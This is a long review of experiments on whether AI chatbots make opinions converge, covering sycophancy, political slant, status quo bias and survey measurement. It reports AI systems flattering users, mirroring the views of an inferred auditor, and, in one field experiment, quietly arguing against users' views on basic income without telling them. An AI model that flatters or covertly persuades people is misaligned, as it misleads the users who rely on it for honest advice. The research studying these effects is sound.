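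The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 kinds of decision, but the evidence was reasonably strong in only ten of them. The only similarly strong evidence of widening came from a question about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Whether the decisions had a correct answer or involved moral questions made no significant difference.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly expected the chatbot to widen the gap. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer. It also described the three yes-or-no decisions in terms of people's certainty, and on this measure the gap narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

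A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. It favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points, compared with 29 for the ordinary chatbot. It narrowed the gap by only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Greater sycophancy removed most of the convergence but did not push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think opinions converged because the chatbot gave people useful information. On decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Opinions also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. They did not converge more in longer conversations, which counts against the idea that opinions converged simply because people had more time to think. These comparisons between conversations are only suggestive, because people helped determine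 what the chatbot said.

One-sided information did not drive people apart, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this is because users expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose the evidence supports a score of 6 for the dam, but a chatbot shifts its advice one point towards each user's side. It recommends 7 to a resident who starts at 8, and 5 to a resident who starts at 2. If both know about this shift, they can work out that the evidence supports 6. The table shows what happens if each then moves a quarter of the way to the score they infer.

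| | Scores the two residents infer | Their new scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | | 8 and 2 | 6 |
| They allow for the one-point slant | 6 and 6 | 7.5 and 3 | 4.5 |
| They take the advice at face value | 7 and 5 | 7.75 and 2.75 | 5 |
| The slant is three points, but they allow for one | 8 and 4 | 8 and 2.5 | 5.5 |

The last row corresponds to the more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered users more than they were used to. The third row represents people who don't realise that chatbots flatter. In the experiment, people who used AI less than once a week converged less than regular users, as this account predicts.

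However, the third row shows that opinions can converge without any such correction, as long as the slanted advice is more moderate than the user's own view. This simpler explanation could apply to Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot, since 38% of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning. Regular users may have converged more because they trusted the chatbot more, not because they were better at discounting its flattery.

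### How the spread can grow while a gap shrinks

Hewitt and colleagues measured how far apart everyone was, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between the averages of two groups. A standard formula connects these quantities:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance between the groups' averages

For two groups of equal size, the gap between their averages adds the square of the gap divided by 4 to the total variance. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap between people who leaned opposite ways was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat. The total variance is 1 in these units, so the gap accounted for 1.03²/4, or about 0.26. The other 0.74 came from disagreement among people who leaned the same way.

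The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap to about 0.81, which reduced the gap's contribution to the total variance to 0.16. If nothing else changed, the total variance would fall to 0.90 and the standard deviation to 0.95, so a clear narrowing of the gap would reduce the overall spread by only 5%. If the variance within the groups grew by about 14%, the overall spread would not fall. These figures are approximate because they pool 30 different decisions and treat the groups as equal in size. Still, they show that Conlon and Schwardmann's result does not imply a large fall in total spread.

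The formula also helps interpret the rise that Hewitt and colleagues found. Democrats and Republicans ended about as far apart as they began, so any extra disagreement probably arose among people with the same party allegiance or none. Party also differs from initial leaning, because many people disagree with their own party about particular proposals. The gap between a proposal's initial supporters and opponents could therefore narrow while the gap between the parties stays the same.

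The topic may also affect whether opinions converge. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks was to divide hours between training two horses. Few people have a settled view on that, so a few relevant considerations can bring them together, whereas many people have firm views about taxes or voting rules. Their one question about public policy concerned an imaginary measure, not associated with any party, that would raise incomes and cause inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity.

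The two results are compatible, since chatbots may bring people closer on practical decisions while leaving political disagreement largely unchanged. The evidence for this difference between topics is indirect, however, because the two experiments also used different chatbots, instructions and comparison groups.

### AI and conversations between people

Lazarsfeld argued that people often take up ideas through conversation with others. If so, what people say to one another after using a chatbot may affect their opinions more than the chat itself, and experiments that stop when the chat ends will miss that effect.

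Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and about opposing views without taking a side. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

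The researchers measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group. It fell during the discussion in all three conditions, by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.56 after the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that reflection with AI may prepare people to reach a deeper consensus. But the distance in the video groups, which had not used AI, fell about two-thirds as much as in the chatbot groups, so most of the narrowing probably came from people talking to each other.

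The difference between 0.37 and 0.56 is also hard to interpret. The reported significance tests check whether each distance fell, not whether it fell more with the chatbot than without it. The figures leave out any change during the seven minutes before the discussion. Written reflection had already made people's positions more extreme than the video did, which may have left those groups with more distance to close. The chatbot mainly led people to reconsider earlier. Over the whole experiment, individual opinions moved by almost the same amount in each condition: 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with written reflection and 0.79 with the video.

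Whether a chatbot supports or opposes people may also affect their later discussions with others. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 83 people. Participants who had prepared with a chatbot that opposed them changed their opinions more when they later talked to another person, while those whose chatbot had supported them used more agreeable language. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a supportive chatbot could make the next conversation more pleasant without making agreement more likely.

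AI can also take part in discussions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes groups of four or five people who talked about AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a program called ArgumentBot introduced arguments that nobody had raised, which widened the range of arguments even when participants knew the contributor was an AI. This is evidence against the idea that AI necessarily narrows what people consider. However, if such a bot drew on the same list everywhere, each group would hear more arguments, but more of them would be the same from group to group.

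Researchers can also measure division by looking at who talks to whom. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people received suggested messages from a language model and could move between discussion groups. Groups with more varied opinions had less positive conversations, but this pattern was weaker when the suggestions were designed to help people relate to the rest of their group. AI could therefore help people with different opinions stay in the same group, which might eventually bring their views together or might just make disagreement easier to live with.

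People can feel less divided without changing their opinions, so asking them how divided the country is cannot replace asking them what they think. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced the distance participants perceived between the parties on the issue by 19% of its starting average, compared with talking to one from their own party that agreed. Participants' own positions became no less extreme. Almost all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later.

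### Eight weeks with a chatbot

All three main experiments were short. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chatted for at most four minutes about each decision, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Adorno thought the culture industry worked through repetition, so the case for his thesis depends more on what happens over months.

For a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a service resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever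 the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

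These averages also imply convergence, because the chatbot pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Quiet persuasion moved opponents 0.057 standard deviations towards the policy and supporters 0.022 away from it, narrowing the gap by about 0.08. The open conversation moved opponents by 0.22 and supporters by 0.42, narrowing the gap by about 0.64, roughly three times what Conlon and Schwardmann found. The researchers made this split after seeing the data, so the figures for quiet persuasion are especially uncertain. Uniform content did not cause the convergence in either case, since the two sides heard opposite arguments.

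The effect did not build up over time. Shifts in the weekly surveys ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was distinguishable from zero. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. This suggests that the influence faded, although people who discussed the economy just before the survey may have differed from the others.

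Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely the chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The researchers had chosen a subject related to work and money, and later added economic news and suggested questions to the service to create more opportunities. When basic income did come up, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

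A separate test on the same service supports this explanation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media, and for some of them the chatbot presented it favourably instead of weighing its pros and cons. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Opinions can therefore shift for weeks when people discuss a subject with a chatbot, but they seldom discuss politics with one. In late September 2026, only about one in 200 of Americans' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting.

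People exposed to the quiet persuasion were somewhat more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Most participants in the autocomplete experiments noticed nothing, so persuasion may be harder to detect in writing suggestions than in conversation.

The field experiment is better evidence about the effect of a company deliberately pushing one view than about the ordinary influence of chatbots. Everyone in it, including the control group, used a chatbot for 12 weeks, so a general narrowing of users' opinions would not have shown up as a difference between the groups. Gerbner had the same problem studying television when almost everyone watched it. Data from everyday use do not fill this gap. The Reddit study could not identify who had used AI, and the WildChat conversations show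 which subjects people raised but not what they believed.

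## Which way opinions move and whose interests that serves

AI can move opinions, but a uniform supply of content could move them in any direction. Adorno and Horkheimer predicted that mass culture would reconcile people to the existing order, and that this would suit the companies supplying it. Either effect can occur without the other. A chatbot might defend a country's present laws even where its maker would profit from repealing them, or promote its maker's interests where those require change.

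### The same policy, old and new

The most direct test of the first half is *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Wynes, Shah and Milardović, 2026), from the University of Waterloo in Canada. Status quo bias is a preference for an arrangement because it already exists.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study that tested six chatbots on policy dilemmas. The researchers wrote 24 dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100% and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which produced 4,800 prompts for each chatbot. A separate AI model sorted the 28,800 replies into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear", and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

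In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Overall, the chatbots backed existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. The researchers estimate that the odds of backing a plan were 7.5 times higher when it already existed. Their estimate is higher than the roughly 4.5 implied by those percentages, probably because it compares versions of the same dilemma instead of pooled totals. Only 6.2% of the variation in replies depended on which chatbot gave them.

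A habit of answering "no" could explain part of this. In the turbine example, both replies amount to "no", first to introducing the pause and then to repealing it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models also tended to say "no" even when a question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing, according to PsyPost. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) avoids this problem because its simulated agents chose among four ways to divide a budget rather than answering yes or no. The researchers described each division in turn as the current one, and every model they tested favoured the division described that way, though GPT-4o did so less.

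People have the same bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a street layout lower when it was planned than when it was already in place. *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* surveyed 5,053 people and found more support for keeping legal drugs legal than for legalising hypothetical drugs with the same properties. The chatbots may therefore have learned their caution from human writing. Without people's answers to the Waterloo dilemmas, nobody can tell whether the chatbots exaggerate the bias.

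The bias was weaker in everyday advice, with no clear sign of it for recipes or home heating. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users from Norway, where the cars sell very well, than to Canadians. In both countries, though, chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people already bought them.

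In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, a researcher who questioned four chatbots about nine environmental problems argues that their answers obscured the responsibility of powerful organisations and favoured cautious, incremental solutions. This charge is much closer to Adorno's. Unlike the Waterloo design, it depends on a judgement about who is responsible and how much change is needed.

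Defending the status quo can go against business interests. The chatbot defended the pause for migrating birds once it was in force, although the pause restricts energy companies. The same tendency would lead it to defend a new tax as soon as a parliament had passed it. It would also pull people in each country towards that country's own laws, so opinions could converge within countries but not between them.

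### The left-of-centre lean

Studies of party politics seem to contradict the prediction, since most of them place language models left of centre. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models included in open-ended answers, which they put first and which they developed most. On all three measures, every model was economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found five models on the economic left in English, Spanish and French. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes with those of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties and found the models closest to progressive and centre-left parties.

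Users also perceive this lean. In a study described in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous replies from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who ran the study, told Fox that they had measured users' perceptions, not the companies' motives (FOX Business, *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

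Part of the lean may come from models tailoring their answers to please the researchers testing them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that strongly divide Americans by party. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican" and rose to 85–93% when the user was identified as a progressive Democrat.

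Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models guess which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time, and in a separate test they usually took the asker for a researcher, pollster or academic. These guesses may not reflect what produces the models' answers. Still, the experiment shows that a conservative who mentions their politics may never see the lean that the questionnaires record.

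Flattery does not fully explain which users models are receptive to. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested four models by having simulated users with different politics argue for the same position. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. The models were more receptive to the left-wing users.

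There is less evidence that the models' slant changes people's opinions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarises an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which supporters of Donald Trump moved towards Joe Biden after debating with a model. The model's slant could have caused this, but so could information that was new to them. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, opinions tended to shift in the same direction after conversations with chatbots as after citizens deliberated with one another, which suggests that slant is not the only possible cause.

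### What counts as the existing order

If a culture industry defends the existing order, its products should not favour reform. A defender of the thesis could reply that models support reform only in the abstract. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) supports this reply. It gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire, and they tended to lean left. It also had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their votes were centrist. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Two models voted "no", which usually means keeping the law as it is, on 83–94% of the referendums. A model can therefore favour fairer taxes in general and still advise against each tax reform.

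The parliamentary study complicates this reply, because the models voted with progressive parties on specific measures too. The difference may arise because many parliamentary motions only ask a government to act, whereas a referendum can change the law. The Swiss results were also unstable. Mistral's and Llama's models changed their answers on 42–50% of the votes depending on the language of the question, so a French speaker and a German speaker could receive opposite advice on the same vote.

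Another reply, that the lean is mainly cultural, explains only part of it. Adorno and Horkheimer were most concerned with ownership and work, and a company can supply socially liberal content without threatening either. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* did find a stronger lean on social questions than on economic ones by one of its measures, but the models were also left of centre on economics.

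A defender might also say that mainstream left-wing opinion is part of the existing order. Lerner and Yvon found in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* that models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left and far right. The models also translated the Greens' speeches poorly, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for the centre.

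Each of these replies makes the thesis harder to refute. The Waterloo study avoids this by defining the existing order as whatever policy is in force. Under that definition, the chatbots' advice fits the prediction whichever party they seem to prefer. If the prediction is instead that the suppliers' products will protect business from the left, the evidence on slant counts against it.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

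The existing order that AI-mediated content supports may also be that of the supplier's country, not the user's. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity, a festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Of these participants, 36 Indians and 29 Americans received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without them.

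The researchers used embeddings to score how similar the Indian and American texts on each topic were. The average similarity was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had AI suggestions. To find the direction of the change, they also tested what happened when only one group had suggestions. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had them and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. Under the shared-target rule, both groups moved towards a common style that was closer to the American one.

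A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for texts people wrote alone and 83.5% for texts they wrote with AI. For the leave request, which mentions no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored about 55% on the AI-assisted texts, which means that little of the national difference remained.

The content changed as well. The AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Indians who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. No Indian who wrote alone chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of those with AI did. Without AI, 54% wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44% with it. These groups were small enough that chance could explain such differences.

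The similarity scores are also less certain than they look, because the significance tests treated the pairs of texts as independent even though each text appears in dozens of pairs. More importantly, Agarwal and colleagues measured what people wrote, not what they believed, and someone who accepts "sushi" to finish a task may not like sushi.

GPT-4o had not been told to favour the West, and adding the instruction "Give American suggestions" changed its behaviour little. It offered Indian suggestions only once the writer had supplied Indian context. Indians also gained less speed than Americans from each suggestion they accepted. This fits the claim that products spread their suppliers' culture, but it conflicts with the claim that they affirm whatever social order the audience lives in. The electric-car advice, by contrast, adapted to the user's country once the prompt named it.

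### Suppliers, owners and governments

A few companies supply most of this content. Eight companies made the 24 models in the perceived-slant study, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, and OpenAI alone reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The companies' chatbots hardly differed on the Waterloo dilemmas, so switching chatbots would not remove the bias. On party politics, xAI's Grok differs somewhat from the others.

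One company's AI-generated content can also reach people through other companies' AI systems. xAI's language model writes the encyclopedia Grokipedia, which other AI systems had cited about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). The study found that Grokipedia's biographies of Republican politicians in the US were further right than Wikipedia's, while those of Democrats were, on average, about the same. The comparison can't show whether xAI intended this.

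A supplier could slant a model on purpose. Elbouanani and colleagues retrained models on either Wikipedia's or Grokipedia's versions of the same 52,304 articles, and found that this could largely erase the models' greater receptiveness to left-wing users, or reverse it. The experiment also shows how a slant can arise without a political decision, because an engineer who chose one encyclopedia over another for its length or licence would also be choosing a slant. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* cites Ceron and colleagues' finding that most of the political material in the English training data they examined leaned left.

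In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and companies have tuned their models on tests of neutrality, according to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall objects that the government's effort does not define ideological bias or explain how to measure it. This leaves those decisions to technology executives. Hall thinks this could lead to healthy competition between models with different views, or to media under billionaires' control.

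AI companies' control over their models' political behaviour looks imperfect. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how consistently they treated pairs of politically opposed requests. OpenAI's average rose from 40.8% for GPT-4 to 64.7% for GPT-5, fell to 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and recovered to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. A company steering firmly towards neutrality, or towards any fixed slant, would probably have steadier scores.

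### What pays

Commercial pressure could favour AI that gives everyone the same view, balances both sides or flatters each user. To measure how much approval each approach would get, Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate AI replies on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. Some replies were models' ordinary answers, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph. The first two columns below show average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column assumes that the two sides are equal in number.

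| What users receive | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conservative case for everyone | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| The liberal case for everyone | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| A balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Each side's own case | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On these figures, a company would please its customers least by giving everyone the same partisan view, so the left-of-centre lean is unlikely to be a strategy for winning approval. Flattery wins the most approval, but only slightly more than balance. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people rated an especially sycophantic chatbot below the ordinary one. However, participants in the approval study read single replies to other people's questions, and someone arguing with a chatbot may dislike balance more.

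A balanced reply also favours some views over others, because giving one paragraph to each side of a current dispute leaves out anything neither side proposes. Adorno would probably have seen this as affirming the existing order, and a neutrality rule that rewarded such replies would spread the bias even if no one favoured a party.

In longer conversations, models tend to agree with the user. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) simulated users discussing 38 topics with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% when users asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when they argued their own case. When users argued, most assistants that had seemed to hold opinions ended up mirroring them. A lean shared by many models would therefore most influence people who ask a neutral question and accept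 the first answer.

Kaiping Chen, who studied how people respond to a chatbot's answers on climate change, told Grist that chatbots have a commercial reason to flatter users, because unhappy users will go to other chatbots. The temptation to flatter should be greatest on the most divisive subjects. Replacing a one-sided reply with a balanced one reduced approval among people on the favored side by less than 10% across all 20 issues, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion.

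## How to tell homogenisation from mere convergence

Suppose the five residents who scored the dam 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 all start using the same chatbot, and a survey a year later shows their scores closer together. Homogenisation would explain the change, but so would several causes that have nothing to do with uniform answers, and different causes need different checks. Researchers also have to deal with a problem that hides a real effect.

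### Events, evidence and the choice of chatbot

A flood in the next valley could push all five residents towards 7 whether or not they used the chatbot. To rule out a shared event like this, researchers need a comparison group that lives through the same months without the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues had no such group when they studied the WildChat conversations, so they looked for abrupt changes when the model was updated. They accept that a coincidence could look like an effect of the update, and they call their evidence early-stage.

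A comparison group is not enough if the chatbot tells its users something true that other people haven't heard. The users would then converge for the same reason as the two residents who read the engineer's records of 100 repairs. Researchers can check for this by giving the comparison group the same information through varied sources, such as a newspaper, a leaflet and a public meeting. If that group's spread falls just as far, uniform supply has added nothing to the convergence. The check works only when researchers can list what the chatbot tells people, which is easier for a dam than for a subject as broad as immigration.

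People also choose their chatbots. If the residents at 4, 5 and 6 like a cautious chatbot and the other two dislike it, its users have a standard deviation of 0.8 before any of them asks about the dam, compared with 2 for the whole town. Randomly assigning chatbots removes this problem. Without random assignment, researchers usually compare users with non-users of the same age, education and politics. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) calls it misleading to say that such characteristics "control for" who chose what. Two people of the same age and party may still differ in how much they dislike an argument, and that could affect both their choice of chatbot and their later opinions.

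### Who answers, and how

The spread can also fall because people drop out. If the resident at 2 ignores the second survey, the other four have a standard deviation of 1.5. Following the same people removes the problem only if they keep answering. When they don't, Manski recommends first working out what can be concluded from the data without any assumptions about the missing answers. The missing resident's score could now be anywhere from 0 to 10. If it is 5.75, the average of the other four, the standard deviation of all five is 1.3. If it is 0, the standard deviation is 2.7. The standard deviation was 2 at the start, so we can't tell from the survey whether the town's opinions drew together or moved apart.

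The limits of a scale can also produce convergence. If a chatbot moves everybody up three points, the scores should become 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11, but on a scale that stops at 10, the 11 is recorded as a 10. That alone lowers the standard deviation from 2 to 1.7. Researchers can avoid this by asking questions on which few people start near either end, or by asking for an amount with no upper limit, such as how much the town should spend.

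Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by more ordinary ones, affects some measures of spread but not others. Suppose four people all hold a view of about 5 but answer 4 or 6 depending on their mood. In the first survey, two say 4 and two say 6. In the second, one person from each pair switches. The average gap between the initial doubters and the initial supporters falls from 2 to 0, yet the standard deviation is 1 both times and nobody has changed their mind. A study that sorts people by their first answer therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions twice without a chatbot, so that only the extra narrowing among chatbot users is counted as an effect. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, so regression to the mean does not explain their result.

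Answers may also become less noisy because people have thought about the question. Someone with a settled view of 6 may say 5 on one day and 7 on another, so:

variance of answers = variance of settled opinions + variance of noise

If settled opinions have a standard deviation of 1.6 and the noise in people's answers has a standard deviation of 1.2, the answers themselves have a standard deviation of 2. A conversation that halves the noise's standard deviation lowers that total to 1.7 without changing any settled opinion. Researchers can estimate the noise by asking everyone the same question twice, a few days apart, both before and after the conversation. The variance of the noise is half the variance of the differences between people's first and second answers. Researchers can also add a group that reflects on the question in writing without AI, as Li and colleagues did in their study of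 group discussions.

### What people write and what they think

Researchers often infer opinions from text, and people now write much of their text with AI. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading it can be to infer opinions from AI-assisted text. In the study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposition. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used one of these responses to write another paragraph, which participants edited until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time.

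A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. A researcher who had only the AI-assisted paragraphs could report that people had become more extreme and more uniformly confident, even though the same writers seemed less so in their own paragraphs.

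Röttger and colleagues attribute the sameness partly to the AI's larger effect on weaker writing. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. Some of that difference is probably regression to the mean, since if readers happened to underrate a paragraph, any second paragraph by the same writer will tend to score higher. But regression to the mean would not shrink the overall spread, so the sameness looks real.

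The simplest way to check whether people hold the opinions they express is to ask them to score their views privately some weeks later, without AI. But some people also use AI to answer surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked 250 Americans about drones and recorded when they copied the questions or pasted in answers. On Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academic researchers, 8% of participants appeared to have used AI for a five-minute survey, compared with 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

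The suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes each, compared with one for the other answers, but they were more similar to one another. Their average embedding similarity was 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. All but five of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, which has a history of careless and fraudulent answers, so some of the difference may come from the site rather than AI.

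Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants recruited from an online platform said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific and led by one of its staff researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that a chatbot could complete surveys undetected, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not test its detector.

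Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish a person who gets help with an answer from a program that completes surveys on its own, and argue that critics have confused the two. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The distinction matters less for measuring how widely opinions vary, because a chatbot-written answer may misstate the person's opinion in either case.

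Even a small share of AI answers in a survey could be mistaken for the effect researchers are looking for. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared respondents to a large American election survey with language models answering as members of the same demographic groups. On abortion, GPT-4 gave one answer more than 95% of the time in about 80% of the groups, while real people in those groups disagreed far more. If a tenth of the people surveyed about the dam let a chatbot answer for them, and it always answered 5, the measured standard deviation would be 1.9 instead of the true 2. If it always answered 8, the measured figure would be 2.1.

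Asking people not to use AI may be enough on some sites. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked appeared to use it, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, though these numbers are too small to be sure. Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly, because 29% of participants then gave unrelated answers or answered open questions with things like "yes". To learn what people really think, researchers could also give the answer a consequence, such as a vote that decides how the study donates money.

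### Non-users who meet AI content anyway

A comparison group can conceal homogenisation if its members encounter AI-mediated content through other people. About one in four web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classified about 9% of 186,000 recent articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. Only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers read disclosed the use of AI. Both prevalence figures depend on automated detectors, and neither measures how much of this text people read.

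If chatbot users move from an average of 5 to 5.5, and non-users who talk to them move from 5 to 5.2, comparing the two groups shows an effect of 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the non-users moved just as far, the comparison would show no effect. Users could also influence non-users more than ordinary conversation would suggest, because Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and that AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted the writer more.

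It is tempting to measure this influence by checking whether non-users' opinions resemble those of the users around them. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed why that fails, and called the difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, and knows nothing about mirrors, can't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person or something else moves both. In the simplest version of his model:

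a person's opinion = a + β × average opinion in the town

Here a is what a person would think without neighbours, and β is the weight they give to the town's average. If everyone follows the rule, the average must equal a / (1 − β). In a town that averages 6, residents could each arrive at 6 alone (a = 6, β = 0), or they could think 3 alone and be pulled up by their neighbours (a = 3, β = 0.5), because 3 + 0.5 × 6 is also 6. Surveying more residents would not distinguish the two cases, since residents would give the same answers in both.

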